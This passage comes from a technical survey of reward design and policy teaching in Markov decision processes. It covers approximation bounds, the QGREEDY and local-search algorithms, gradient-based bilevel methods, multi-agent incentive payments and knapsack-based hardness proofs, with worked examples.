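Every admissible policy has a worst loss in Q-value of at least $\Delta_Q$, which gives the term $\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\Delta_Q$. Its score loss is at least $\mu_{\min}\Delta_Q$, which gives the term with $\lambda$. The version of the bound that uses the score gap follows the same way, because no policy's score loss exceeds its worst loss in Q-value.

Ma and colleagues study an agent that estimates rewards from recorded data and an attacker who alters the records to induce one named policy. They require a lead of $\varepsilon$ in Q-value in every state, so their limits contain no occupancies. Let $\Delta(\varepsilon)$ be the largest shift in Q-values that any state needs, including this lead. If the data contain one record for each state-action pair, the minimum Euclidean cost lies between

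$$\tfrac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\Delta(\varepsilon)\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac{1+\gamma}{2}\,\Delta(\varepsilon)\sqrt{|S|\,|A|}.$$

For the upper bound, the attacker raises the Q-values of all target actions by $\Delta(\varepsilon)/2$, lowers all other Q-values by the same amount, and then computes the rewards that produce these Q-values.

One example has two states. Staying in either state earns 1, moving to the other earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Always staying is worth 10, while moving once and then staying is worth 9. To make the agent always move, with a lead of 1, the attacker needs a shift of 2. The bounds place the minimum cost between 0.1 and 3.8. The true minimum is 2, which the attacker achieves by swapping the two rewards in both states.

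The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the lower limit weak for patient agents. For an agent that maximises its average reward per step, without discounting, the limit would disappear altogether. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), an earlier version of the work by Rakhsha and colleagues, replaces $(1-\gamma)/2$ in this case by $\alpha/2$, where

$$\alpha=\min_{s,a,s',a'}\ \sum_{x}\min\bigl(P(s,a,x),\,P(s',a',x)\bigr).$$

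$\alpha$ is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs. If every action has at least a 30% chance of sending the agent back to a common starting point, $\alpha$ is at least 0.3. Such restarts limit how long a choice can affect later rewards, and therefore how much influence a small reward change can accumulate. If two actions lead with certainty to different states, $\alpha$ is zero and provides no such limit.

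### Why the lower and upper limits are so far apart

This is partly because the proofs are loose and partly because processes with the same Q-value gap can have very different costs. Suppose the agent chooses once between two final states and stays in the chosen one forever. At $\gamma=0.9$, one extra unit of reward in a final state adds 9 to the Q-value of the action that leads there. If we ignore the margin, the minimum cost of closing a gap of $\Delta$ is about $0.08\Delta$, compared with the lower bound of $0.05\Delta$.

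At the other extreme, suppose actions don't affect transitions and the only permitted action in each state is worth $\Delta$ less than a forbidden one. Changing a reward in one state then doesn't help in any other, so the designer has to close every gap separately. The lowest-cost design raises the permitted action's reward by $\Delta/2$ and lowers the forbidden action's by the same amount in each state. Its total cost is $\sqrt{|S|/2}\,\Delta$, again ignoring the margin, which is 71% of the upper limit's main term, $\sqrt{|S|}\,\Delta$.

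The Q-value gap alone therefore cannot determine the cost much more precisely. Any better estimate has to account for which states share later rewards, and the hardness proof depends on this kind of sharing.

### Computing the Q-value gap

The score gap is easy to compute: remove the forbidden actions, solve the remaining planning problem, and compare the result with the unrestricted optimum. The Q-value gap looks harder because it is a minimum over all admissible policies, and there can be exponentially many. Banihashem and colleagues compute it with an algorithm called QGREEDY, which works as follows:

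1. Compute the optimal Q-values under the original rewards. For each permitted action, record its loss, meaning how much less it is worth than the best action in the same state.
2. In each remaining state, select the remaining permitted action with the smallest loss. Save these selections as a candidate policy.
3. Find the remaining state where the selected action has the largest loss. Save this loss as the candidate's value.
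4. Delete that state. Then delete every action that might lead to a deleted state, and every state that has no actions left. Repeat these deletions until nothing changes.
5. If all possible starting states remain, return to step 2. Otherwise, stop and output the candidate with the smallest saved value.

An agent starts in one state and can go north or south before finishing. Going north has a loss of 1, but the only permitted action in the northern state has a loss of 5. Going south has a loss of 2, and the only permitted action in the southern state has a loss of 1. Each of the three states also has a forbidden action with a loss of zero.

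In the first round, the algorithm selects north at the start, because 1 is less than 2. The largest loss is 5, in the northern state, so the algorithm deletes that state and the action that leads to it. In the second round, it selects south, and the largest loss is 2, at the start. Deleting the starting state ends the search. The algorithm outputs the southern route, with a Q-value gap of 2.

An earlier candidate can be better than the last, because deleting actions can leave only worse actions. The algorithm therefore has to store all the candidates. If going south had a loss of 6 instead of 2, the second candidate would have a value of 6, and the algorithm would return the northern route, with a value of 5.

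Each candidate policy stays within the states that remained when the algorithm saved it, because no remaining action can lead outside them. Its true worst loss is therefore at most the saved value.

Suppose some admissible policy had a worst loss below all the saved values. In the first round, this policy cannot visit the state that the algorithm deletes, because every permitted action there has a loss of at least the saved value. The further deletions in that round don't affect the policy, because they remove only actions that might lead to a deleted state and states left with no actions. The same argument applies in every later round, so every state the policy visits, including the starting states, would survive to the end. But the algorithm stops only after deleting a starting state, so no such policy exists.

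Each pass through the deletions removes at least one state, so there are at most $|S|$ passes. A pass checks at most $|S|^2|A|$ transition probabilities. For 20 states and 5 actions, the procedure needs at most 40,000 checks, in addition to solving the original planning problem once.

The measure is easy to minimise because it depends only on the worst state. For any threshold, we can discard the permitted actions with larger losses and check whether the agent can act forever using only the rest. At most $|S||A|$ thresholds need checking. The losses are also fixed in advance, since they come from the original rewards and assume that the agent acts optimally afterwards. The true cost has neither property, because it combines changes across states and one new reward can help steer the agent in many of them.

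This simplification can lead QGREEDY to choose a policy that requires large changes to the rewards. For example, it chooses a route with nine losses of 1 over a route with a single loss of 1.1. Under the simple design from the upper bound, the reward increases have a norm of 3 along the first route and 1.1 along the second. QGREEDY also doesn't take the original score into account, and in one test grid its policy moves back and forth between two cells without reaching the goal.

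### An approximation guarantee

Banihashem and colleagues don't state an approximation ratio, but one follows from their limits when $\lambda=0$. The relative value is then simply the surrogate's minimum cost, $C^*$, and the lower limit gives

$$\Delta_Q\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,C^*.$$

Inducing the QGREEDY policy costs at most $\sqrt{|S|}\,\Delta_Q+E$. Combining the two inequalities gives

$$C_{\text{QGREEDY}}\ \le\ \frac{2\sqrt{|S|}}{1-\gamma}\,C^*+E.$$

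For 20 states and a discount factor of 0.9, the factor is 89. With 100 states, it is 200.

QGREEDY finds the policy, and the convex program for a given policy then finds the rewards, all in polynomial time. The program may not reach the exact minimum cost for that policy, but its solution costs no more than the simple design that gives the upper bound, because that design satisfies the program's constraints.

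The inequality also holds, with no additional error, if $C^*$ is the minimum cost of the original problem. The proof of the lower bound uses only the fact that the design makes some admissible policy optimal, which is also true of the best design for the original problem.

When the original score matters too, the better choice of policy depends on $\lambda$. If we leave out $E$, dividing each upper limit by the corresponding lower limit gives a guaranteed ratio for $\Phi$. With 20 states, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\mu_{\min}=0.01$, the ratios are:

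| $\lambda$ | Inducing the best-scoring admissible policy | Inducing the QGREEDY policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 89 |
| 1 | 96 | 91 |
| 10 | 11 | 96 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 99 |

For large $\lambda$, the lost score makes up most of $\Phi$. The best-scoring admissible policy loses the least score, so its approximation ratio approaches 1. For small $\lambda$, the cost of the reward changes matters more, and QGREEDY has the better guarantee.

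### Why this does not contradict the hardness theorem

The hardness theorem rules out efficient algorithms with an approximation ratio of $(|S||A|)^{(1-p)/2}$, unless P equals NP. The guarantee for QGREEDY is consistent with this because it is too weak to separate the "yes" and "no" instances in the proof, where tiny occupancies make $E$ enormous.

For six elements and three sets, with $\gamma=0.9$, $p=0.5$ and a margin of 0.05, the construction has about 29 billion states and a smallest positive occupancy of about $1.2\times10^{-12}$. In the version for the surrogate, "yes" instances cost at most $2\times10^{10}$ and "no" instances cost more than $1.2\times10^{13}$. The additive term in the guarantee is about $1.5\times10^{16}$, over a thousand times the lower bound for "no" instances, so an algorithm could meet the guarantee on a "yes" instance and still return a cost that is also possible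 for a "no" instance.

The same is true of all the surrogate's hard instances in the published construction. With $3k$ elements and $L$ sets, the additive term is $\frac{L}{\sqrt k}(|S||A|)^{p/2}$ times the threshold for "no" instances. This factor is always more than 1 because the construction assumes $L\ge k$.

QGREEDY's guarantee would be consistent with the hardness theorem even without the additive term. The copies in the construction make $|S|$ larger than $(|S||A|)^{1-p}$, so $\sqrt{|S|}$ alone exceeds the factor in the theorem. In the six-element instance, QGREEDY's factor is about 3.4 million, whereas the theorem rules out a factor of 586.

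### When the limits are informative

The upper limits are most useful when the margin is small and no policy reaches any state only rarely. Long chains of states are a problem even without chance, because discounting reduces the occupancy at every step. Suppose some policy passes through all the states one after another, with $\gamma=0.9$, four actions per state and a margin of only 0.001:

| States | $\mu_{\min}$ | $E$ |
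|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.066 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.014 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 0.00057 | 25 |
| 100 | 0.0000030 | 6,800 |

If typical rewards are around 1, the limit is informative for 5 or 20 states and practically useless for 100. Random transitions can make the limit worse because the probabilities along a path multiply.

Banihashem and colleagues remark that their limits are efficiently computable from the parameters of the process, but $\mu_{\min}$ can be hard to compute. Suppose an agent travels on a road map from a fixed starting place, moves with certainty and can leave the map anywhere. At a discount factor of 0.9, the smallest positive occupancy belongs to the last place on the longest route that never repeats a place. Computing $\mu_{\min}$ would therefore show whether some route visits every place exactly once, which is NP-hard to decide.

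A designer can avoid this problem by first choosing a policy and then using that policy's occupancies. The designer can compute the leads that the convex program requires for the policy in polynomial time, and their norm can replace $E$ in the upper limit. In the example with *risky* and *safe*, this norm is 0.5, whereas $E$ is 1.36. The policy's smallest occupancy can also replace $\mu_{\min}$ in the factor $1/\mu_{\min}$.

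Solving the program and comparing its actual cost with the lower limit works even better. At $\lambda=0$, the program's design for *safe* costs 0.84 and the lower limit is 0.055, so the design is within a factor of 15 of the optimum. The design is actually optimal, so even this comparison can be very pessimistic. This is partly because the lower limit ignores the margin. Its proof only requires the induced action to match the best one, not to beat it.

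If a margin in Q-values is enough, the designer can avoid dividing by occupancies. The simple design then lowers each alternative by $\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon/\mu_{\min}$, and the additive term shrinks to at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{|S||A|}$. For the chain of 100 states, this term would fall from 6,800 to 0.02. However, the agent might follow a policy that makes a serious mistake in a state it rarely reaches, because such a mistake hardly lowers the policy's score.

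## Searching for a cheap design without a global guarantee

QGREEDY and the best-scoring admissible policy each give the designer one candidate, and neither method computes what that candidate would cost to induce. The convex program for a named policy can price any candidate, so a designer can also try several and keep the best. Banihashem and colleagues do this with a local search, CONSTRAIN&OPTIMIZE:

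1. Find the admissible policy with the highest original score. Solve the convex program for it and record its objective value, which is the cost of the design minus $\lambda$ times the original score.
2. List the states that the current policy visits, starting with the one where its action loses the most Q-value compared with the unrestricted optimum. A large loss suggests that the action is expensive to induce.
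3. Take the next state on the list and forbid the current policy's action there. Find the best-scoring policy that remains and price it in the same way.
4. If the new policy has a lower objective value, make it the current policy, keep the new prohibition for good and return to step 2. Otherwise, lift the prohibition and repeat step 3.
5. Stop when no state on the list leads to an improvement.

The search must stop, because each improvement permanently removes one action in one state. With 20 states and 5 actions, it makes at most 100 improvements and evaluates at most 20 candidates before each one, so it solves about 2,000 convex programs at worst.

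It also accepts only improvements, so its final objective value is never higher than that of its starting policy. The upper limit that the score gap gives for the best-scoring admissible policy therefore applies to the result too. If the designer also computes a design for the QGREEDY policy and keeps the better of the two, the upper limit from the Q-value gap applies as well.

### How the search can miss a much cheaper design

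Suppose an agent chooses once between four actions with rewards of 10, 9, 8.9 and 8.6, and only the first is forbidden. The first three lead to the same final state and the fourth leads to a different one. The agent stays in its final state forever and receives no reward there. The discount factor is 0.9, the designer cares only about cost, and the margin is negligible.

| Action to induce | Cheapest change to the rewards | Cost |
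|---|---|---|
| Worth 9 | Raise it by 0.5 and lower the forbidden action by 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Worth 8.9 | Raise it by 0.55 and lower the forbidden action by 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Worth 8.6 | Mainly raise the reward in its final state and lower it in the other, by 0.077 each | 0.11 |

A small change to a final state's reward can induce the last action because the agent collects that change at every later step. The search starts with the action worth 9. When it forbids that action, re-planning selects the action worth 8.9, which costs more, so the search rejects it and stops. It never evaluates the action worth 8.6, which would cost less than a sixth as much. QGREEDY also selects the action worth 9. Setting $\lambda=1$ does not help, although the lower-cost action loses only 0.04 in score.

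The search fails here because it evaluates only one replacement action per state, chosen by its score. It can also miss a policy that requires lower-scoring actions in two states at once, if neither change is an improvement on its own. Since prohibitions are permanent, an early improvement can rule out an action that the best policy uses.

### Three small grids

Banihashem and colleagues tested the search on three navigation grids, with a discount factor of 0.9, $\lambda=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. In each grid, the agent returns to the start after reaching a goal. Lower objective values are better.

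| Grid | Best-scoring admissible policy | QGREEDY | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Hacked action | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass and mud | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

In the cliff grid, reaching the goal gives a reward of 20, any other step gives −1, and the designer forbids moves onto the cells along the edge. The best-scoring admissible policy takes a longer route that avoids the edge. The local search kept this policy because it found nothing better. The QGREEDY policy never reaches the goal in this grid.

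The second grid has goals worth 50, 10 and 5. An attacker might hijack the action that leads to the goal worth 50, so the designer forbids that action. The best-scoring admissible policy heads for the goal worth 10. On the way, the agent has a 20% chance of slipping upwards, which brings the goal worth 50 within reach, so the designer has to make that goal unattractive. The local search instead found a policy that heads for the goal worth 5, where the designer mainly has to make up the difference between 5 and 10. This lowered the objective value by 11.14, but QGREEDY alone lowered it by 9.96.

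The third grid has 24 states. The agent earns 10 for walking on grass that the designer wants to protect, and 50 at either of two goals. The best-scoring admissible policy walks around the grass to the goal that the agent would have chosen anyway. The local search finds a policy that leads to the other goal, which scores lower but takes a smaller change to the rewards to induce.

For a fixed policy and margin, the objective value falls linearly with $\lambda$, at a rate equal to the policy's original score. Raising $\lambda$ therefore helps the best-scoring admissible policy most. A larger $\varepsilon$ hurts that policy more than those found by QGREEDY and the local search, which Banihashem and colleagues attribute to these two methods taking cost into account. Across the settings they tried, the local search did at least as well as both alternatives.

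Banihashem and colleagues do not report the optimal values, so it is hard to judge from these results how close the search comes to the optimum. The 3.82 in the second grid might be the best possible value or far from it. The results also cover only one layout of each kind, and the method needs a table of all states and actions, which rules out large processes.

### Following a gradient instead

A designer can also adjust the rewards in small steps, following the gradient of the objective. But an exact planner changes its behaviour only in jumps, so the gradient of the designer's value is usually zero. Most gradient methods therefore assume a smoother agent, which maximises its reward plus a temperature $\tau$ times the entropy (the randomness) of its choices. Its unique optimal policy takes each action with probability

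$$\pi(a\mid s)\ \propto\ e^{Q(s,a)/\tau},$$

where the Q-values include the future entropy terms. These probabilities vary smoothly with the rewards.

Recall the agent that earns 1 from one action and 0 from another, while the designer earns 1 only from the second. Suppose the designer currently offers a bonus of 0.5 on the second action:

| Temperature | Probability of the second action | Gradient of the designer's value | Bonus needed for a probability of 99% |
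|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.07 | 1.46 |
| 0.01 | $2\times10^{-22}$ | $2\times10^{-20}$ | 1.05 |

At the higher temperature, the gradient shows that a larger bonus would help, but the agent needs a bonus well above the 1 that an exact planner requires. At the lower temperature, the agent is almost an exact planner and the gradient is practically zero again.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Model Design for Markov Decision Process*, update the design after predicting the agent's response. Their method needs access to the agent's computations. Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*, need only samples of the agent's behaviour. The agent finds a nearly optimal policy by any method it likes, and the designer observes some of its runs. From these, the designer estimates how each design parameter $x$ affects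 the advantage $A(s,a)$, meaning the Q-value of an action minus the average Q-value in that state. The probabilities then change at the rate

$$\frac{d\pi(a\mid s)}{dx}=\frac{1}{\tau}\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\partial A(s,a)}{\partial x}.$$

The designer combines these rates with its own payoffs, takes a small step and repeats. After $T$ steps, the expected squared gradient is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ if the agent plans accurately enough. So the method approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. That point can be the optimum, a much worse local optimum or a saddle point.

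One test shows how a search can get stuck in a local optimum. An agent crosses a grid of four rooms to one of two goals, and the designer uses penalties to steer it through a marked cell. Light penalties are enough for one goal, but for the other the designer has to block the shortest route. In one setting, the method of Thoma and colleagues reached a value of 0.91. An adapted version of the method by Chen and colleagues reached 0.58, and a method that estimates gradients from objective values alone reached 0.59, because neither blocked the route. Thoma and colleagues chose this setting to show that random errors in a sampled gradient can help a search escape a local optimum. Across all nine settings, their method was clearly ahead in only two, and the adapted method was ahead by about 0.1 in the three with the highest temperature.

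Some proofs avoid this problem by assuming the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of the shortfall from the optimal value. This makes every stationary point a global optimum. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) removes this condition on the designer's objective and reduces the number of samples needed for an error of $\epsilon$ from roughly $\epsilon^{-3}$ to $\epsilon^{-2}$. But without the condition, a zero gradient no longer implies an optimal design.

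An agent with several optimal policies may jump between them. Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, avoid this problem by fixing a randomised training algorithm and judging a design by the policies that this algorithm produces on average. This makes the objective well defined, and their method reaches a stationary point of it. However, the guarantee does not cover an agent that plans in some other way. Halving the permitted error in the agent's policy also multiplies the bound on the number of samples by 64.

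### Paying several agents at once

*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) studies several agents that plan independently, while the designer's value depends on their joint behavior. The designer offers agent $i$ non-negative payments $x_i(s,a)$ and subtracts their weighted cost from its own value.

The method represents policies by action probabilities, which it adjusts either directly or through a softmax with a temperature. It needs no entropy term in the agents' rewards and allows each agent to have several optimal policies, but it assumes that agents break ties in the designer's favour. A single constraint makes them plan optimally:

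$$q(x,\pi)=\sum_i V_i(\pi_i;x_i)-\sum_i \max_{\pi'}V_i(\pi';x_i)\ \ge\ 0.$$

No agent's value can exceed its maximum, so $q$ reaches zero only if every agent's policy is optimal. The method updates payments and policies together, using the algorithm from *BOME! Bilevel Optimization Made Easy* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2022). Each step follows the gradient of the designer's objective, plus enough of the gradient of $q$ to reduce any shortfall in the agents' values.

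The convergence theorem guarantees only a stationary point. Ye and colleagues note that their stationarity condition is necessary but not sufficient for a local optimum, so the result may not be even locally optimal. The theorem's measure of error combines the remaining gradient with the agents' shortfall. With the best step size, the bound on this error falls with the fourth root of the number of iterations, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many iterations.

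The theorem also assumes that $q$ is differentiable at every iteration. An agent's maximum value is the highest of several linear functions of the payments, one for each deterministic policy, so it is not differentiable where policies with different visits tie for the maximum. Without a margin, the cheapest payments that change an agent's behaviour create exactly such a tie.

The proof also has a gap. It requires one constant that makes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition hold for the agents' values under all policies, but Wei and colleagues choose the constant separately for each policy. Suppose a softmax agent takes an action worth 1 with probability $p$ and an action worth 0 otherwise. The squared gradient of its value is proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$, and its value is $1-p$ below the optimum. The ratio of the squared gradient to this shortfall goes to zero as $p$ does, so no single constant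 works unless the action probabilities are bounded away from zero.

An example by Wei and colleagues shows how much stationary points can differ. Two agents each head for their own goal. Diverting one of them is worth 5 to the designer, and diverting both is worth 6. The first agent changes course for a payment of 1, and the second for 2.

| Payments | Designer's value minus payments |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 |
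| (1, 0) | 4 |
| (0, 2) | 3 |
| (1, 2) | 3 |

All four are stationary points. From (0, 0), any small payment costs money and changes nothing. From (0, 2), a slightly smaller payment loses the 5, and a small payment to the first agent changes nothing. If the agents instead follow a softmax with a temperature of 0.05, a payment of 1 diverts the first agent only half the time. The best payment near (1, 0) is then 1.23, and the designer's objective is 3.72 instead of 4.

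Wei and colleagues also tested the algorithm on a 6×6 grid with two robots, which prefer a goal worth 10 to two others worth 8. The designer wants both to end up at the less preferred goals. All runs began with payments of 2, but with different policies:

| Starting policies | Final payments | Designer's objective |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robots | 1.62 and 1.82 | 0.07 |
| Best for the designer | 3.23 and 4.36 | 8.94 |
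| One robot likely to reach a less preferred goal, the other unlikely | 3.23 and 0.51 | 1.75 |

When the algorithm started from the robots' own preferred policies, it lowered the two payments and saved a little money. It found the valuable design only when it started from the behaviour the designer wanted. This result comes from a single small grid, but it suggests that the starting points should include the policies the designer most wants.

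### Checking a finished design

A designer should test the result of any of these searches with separate calculations. The first step is to solve the agent's planning problem again under the final rewards, without smoothing, and confirm that the optimal policy is admissible. The final policy from a gradient method may be optimal only because of a tie.

The next step is to measure the margin. For a policy $\pi$ that the designer wants to induce, forbid its action in one visited state, re-plan and note the best score that remains. Then restore the action and do the same for every other visited state with an alternative. The margin is

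$$m=\rho^{\pi,R}-\max_{s:\,\mu^\pi(s)>0}\ \max_{\pi':\,\pi'(s)\neq\pi(s)}\rho^{\pi',R}.$$

Every policy that differs from $\pi$ in a visited state is covered by at least one of these calculations, so the result is exact. If $\pi$ visits 20 states, the check requires solving at most 20 planning problems.

If $m$ is larger than the required $\varepsilon$, the designer may be able to spend less by shrinking all the reward changes by a common factor. The margin is the minimum of several linear functions of that factor, so the factors that keep the margin at least $\varepsilon$ form an interval, and bisection finds the smallest one. If $m$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, the designer can solve the convex program for $\pi$ with the required margin.

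Finally, the designer can compare the result with a bound on what any design could achieve. For admissible policy teaching, the designer adds $\lambda$ times the unrestricted optimal score to the objective value, then divides this relative value by the larger of the two lower limits. Suppose $\lambda=1$, the discount factor is 0.9, the objective value is 3.8, the unrestricted optimum scores 6 and the score gap is 4. The relative value is $3.8+6=9.8$ and the score gap gives a lower limit of $1.05\times4=4.2$, so the design's relative value is within a factor of about 2.3 of the optimum.

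When a designer has its own reward function, no design can be worth more to it than controlling the agents directly and paying nothing. In the robot grid, this upper limit is 10, so the design worth 8.94 is at most 1.06 below the optimum, which the convergence theorem could not guarantee. The other two designs are 9.93 and 8.25 below the limit, even though the algorithm had converged in both cases and the robots' policies were even closer to optimal.

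## A fixed budget and the designer's own objective

Suppose a designer has a fixed budget for bonuses and wants to maximise its own reward function. It gains nothing from unspent budget, so its problem is to find the policy it values most among those the budget can induce.

### Choosing bonuses as packing a knapsack

Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard with a process that lasts only two steps. From the start state, chance sends the agent to one of $N$ states with equal probability. In state $i$, the agent has two actions, both of which end the process:

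- The default action earns nothing for the agent or the designer.
- The costly action gives the agent a reward of $-c_i$ and the designer a reward of $v_i$.

Without bonuses, the agent always takes the default action. A bonus of $c_i$ on the costly action creates a tie, which the agent breaks in the designer's favour. A smaller bonus changes nothing, and a larger one wastes money. If $b_i$ is the bonus in state $i$, the designer's value is

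$$\frac1N\sum_{i:\,b_i\ge c_i}v_i.$$

This is the knapsack problem, with an item of weight $c_i$ and value $v_i$ for each state and a weight limit equal to the budget. If a set of items fits, the designer can offer $c_i$ in each corresponding state and stay within the budget. Conversely, given any design within the budget, we can pack the items whose states have bonuses of at least $c_i$, because their total weight is at most the sum of the bonuses. The best design therefore gives the best packing, which completes the reduction.

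Here is an example with three states and a budget of 0.7:

| State | Cost to the agent | Value to the designer | Value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.80 |

States 1 and 2 are the only pair that fits within the budget. They use all of it and earn the designer $1.0/3\approx0.33$. A designer who starts with the state that gives the most value per unit of budget would choose state 3. The remaining 0.2 is not enough for either other state, so this design earns only $0.9/3=0.30$.

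When the budget grows, the designer may also have to redo the design instead of adding to it. With a budget of 0.5, the designer should put reward on state 3. With 0.7, it should move the reward to states 1 and 2, and with 0.8, to states 1 and 3.

Taking the best ratio first can do much worse than in this example. Suppose one state has a cost of 0.01 and a value of 0.02, and another has a cost and a value of 0.7. With a budget of 0.7, the rule picks the first state, and the second no longer fits. The designer can guarantee at least half the best value by comparing the rule's choice with the most valuable single state that fits in the full budget, and keeping the better of the two. The states that the rule picks before one first fails to fit, together with that state, are worth at least as much as any selection within the budget. Either the picked states or the one that failed to fit must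 therefore be worth at least half the best value.

### A chain of decisions without chance

Zhang and Parkes had already proved NP-hardness in 2008 with a different construction, for the case where incentives depend only on the state and expected discounted payments are limited. In their construction, the agent considers $n$ items in a row, moving to a "take" or "leave" state for each. In the take state for item $i$, the agent's reward is $-c_i\gamma^{-i}$ and the designer's is $v_i\gamma^{-i}$. The factor $\gamma^{-i}$ cancels the discounting accumulated by then. At $\gamma=0.9$, the third item in the example would give the agent −0.69 and the designer 1.23.

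An incentive of $c_i\gamma^{-i}$ in the take state is just enough to make the agent take item $i$, and it adds $c_i$ to the discounted payments. The spending limit therefore corresponds to the knapsack's weight limit.

The chain has $2n+2$ states but $2^n$ paths, because paths that separate at one item can meet again at the next. With 20 items, there are 42 states and over a million paths. In a deterministic tree, paths that separate never meet again, so there are only as many complete paths as leaves, and the designer can check them all. Ben-Porat and colleagues' process is also a tree, but its first step is random, so a single policy includes a separate choice in each of the $N$ states.

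The problem is hard whether the budget limits the bonuses offered or the expected payments. In the process with a random first step, the agent collects each bonus with probability $1/N$, so limiting expected payments to $B/N$ leads to the same choice of items as limiting the bonuses to $B$.

### Why the strict limit matters

Zhang and Parkes show that the problem remains NP-hard when the designer subtracts the payments from its own value and still has a spending limit. They leave open how hard it is without a limit.

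If incentives can depend on the action, there is a simple answer. Let $V_R^*$ be the value that the agent can obtain without incentives, and $V_R^\pi$ the value of following $\pi$ without them. The agent can always ignore non-negative incentives and still get at least $V_R^*$, so the designer must pay at least $V_R^*-V_R^\pi$ in expectation to induce $\pi$. Bonuses that compensate the agent for its loss in each state achieve exactly this amount. The designer's value after payments is then

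$$V_G^\pi-(V_R^*-V_R^\pi)=V_G^\pi+V_R^\pi-V_R^*.$$

The last term is constant, so the designer only has to solve an ordinary planning problem whose reward is the sum of its own reward and the agent's. In the example, the designer gains more from each state than the agent loses, so it should reward the agent for visiting all three. *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (2020) also reports a polynomial-time solution for a designer who has no budget limit and knows the agent's motivation.

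The problem is also easy when the budget limits only the average payment. Suppose the designer may announce a different design for each run, and expected payments must average at most $0.7/3$ across runs. The designer can pay for states 1 and 3 in two thirds of the runs, and for state 3 alone in the rest. The average payment is then exactly $0.7/3$, and the average value is 0.41, compared with 0.33 for the best fixed design. Averages are linear, so a linear program can find the best mixture of policies in any finite MDP, again provided that incentives can depend on the action. The knapsack problem arises when the designer must commit to one design and the agent either takes the costly action in a state or does not.

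### An exact method for small problems

For the version with a strict limit, Zhang and Parkes formulate a mixed integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each state and action, a variable $X_{sa}$ is 1 if the agent takes $a$ in $s$, and 0 otherwise. The program chooses these variables and the incentives $\Delta(s)$ together:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max\quad & V_G(\text{start})\\
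\text{subject to}\quad & Q(s,a)=R(s)+\Delta(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')V(s')\\
& Q(s,a)\le V(s)\le Q(s,a)+M(1-X_{sa})\\
& |V_G(s)-Q_G(s,a)|\le M_G(1-X_{sa})\\
& |V_\Delta(s)-Q_\Delta(s,a)|\le M_\Delta(1-X_{sa})\\
& V_\Delta(\text{start})\le D_{\max},\qquad 0\le\Delta(s)\le\Delta_{\max}\\
& \sum_a X_{sa}=1,\qquad X_{sa}\in\{0,1\}
\end{aligned}
$$

The constraints on $Q$ and $V$ make the agent plan optimally. $V(s)$ must be at least the Q-value of every action. For the selected action, $1-X_{sa}$ is zero, so $V(s)$ must also be at most that action's Q-value. The selected action therefore has the highest Q-value in $s$. For all other actions, the constant $M$ is large enough that the upper bound has no effect.

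$Q_G$ and $Q_\Delta$ satisfy the same kind of equation as $Q$, with the designer's reward $G(s)$ or the incentive $\Delta(s)$ in place of $R(s)+\Delta(s)$. Here the program does not look for the best action. It only evaluates the agent's choices, once for their worth to the designer and once for the payments. If ties are a concern, an extra constraint can require the selected action to beat every other by a margin of $\varepsilon$ in Q-value:

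$$V(s)-Q(s,a)+\varepsilon X_{sa}\ge\varepsilon.$$

Fixing all the $X_{sa}$ specifies a policy and leaves a linear program. To avoid solving one for every policy, a solver first allows fractional $X_{sa}$, which gives an upper bound on the designer's value. It then fixes the variables to 0 or 1 one at a time and discards any branch whose upper bound is below the value of a design it has already found.

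This works less well when $M$ is large. Zhang and Parkes set it to

$$M=\frac{\Delta_{\max}+\max_s R(s)-\min_s R(s)}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the agent's rewards lie between 0 and 2 and incentives are at most 1, $M$ is 10 at $\gamma=0.7$ and 300 at $\gamma=0.99$. With five actions and every $X_{sa}$ at 0.2, $V(s)$ may exceed each Q-value by up to $0.8M$. The fractional program then hardly restricts the agent's behaviour, so its upper bounds are too loose to rule out many branches.

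Zhang and Parkes tested the program on small grids in which a child walks home from school and may stop at a park. The parents want the child to come home, preferably without stopping. The child has five actions, and the discount factor is 0.7. Problems with 16 states took about 20 seconds on a desktop computer of the time, and problems with 20 states took 4 to 7 minutes. The time roughly doubled with each extra state, while the number of policies grows fivefold. At that rate, a problem with 30 states would take the same machine three to five days. Faster computers and solvers make larger problems practical, but the time still grows exponentially.

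### Hardness that rounding can remove

The knapsack problem is NP-hard, but only because its numbers can have many digits. If we measure costs and values in tenths, the example has costs of 3, 4 and 5, values of 5, 5 and 9, and a budget of 7. We can solve it by filling in a table of the best total value for each possible budget, adding one state at a time:

| States considered | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
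|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

Each entry is either the entry above it or the new state's value plus the entry in the row above for the money left after paying for that state, whichever is larger. The final 10 corresponds to the value of 1.0 for states 1 and 2.

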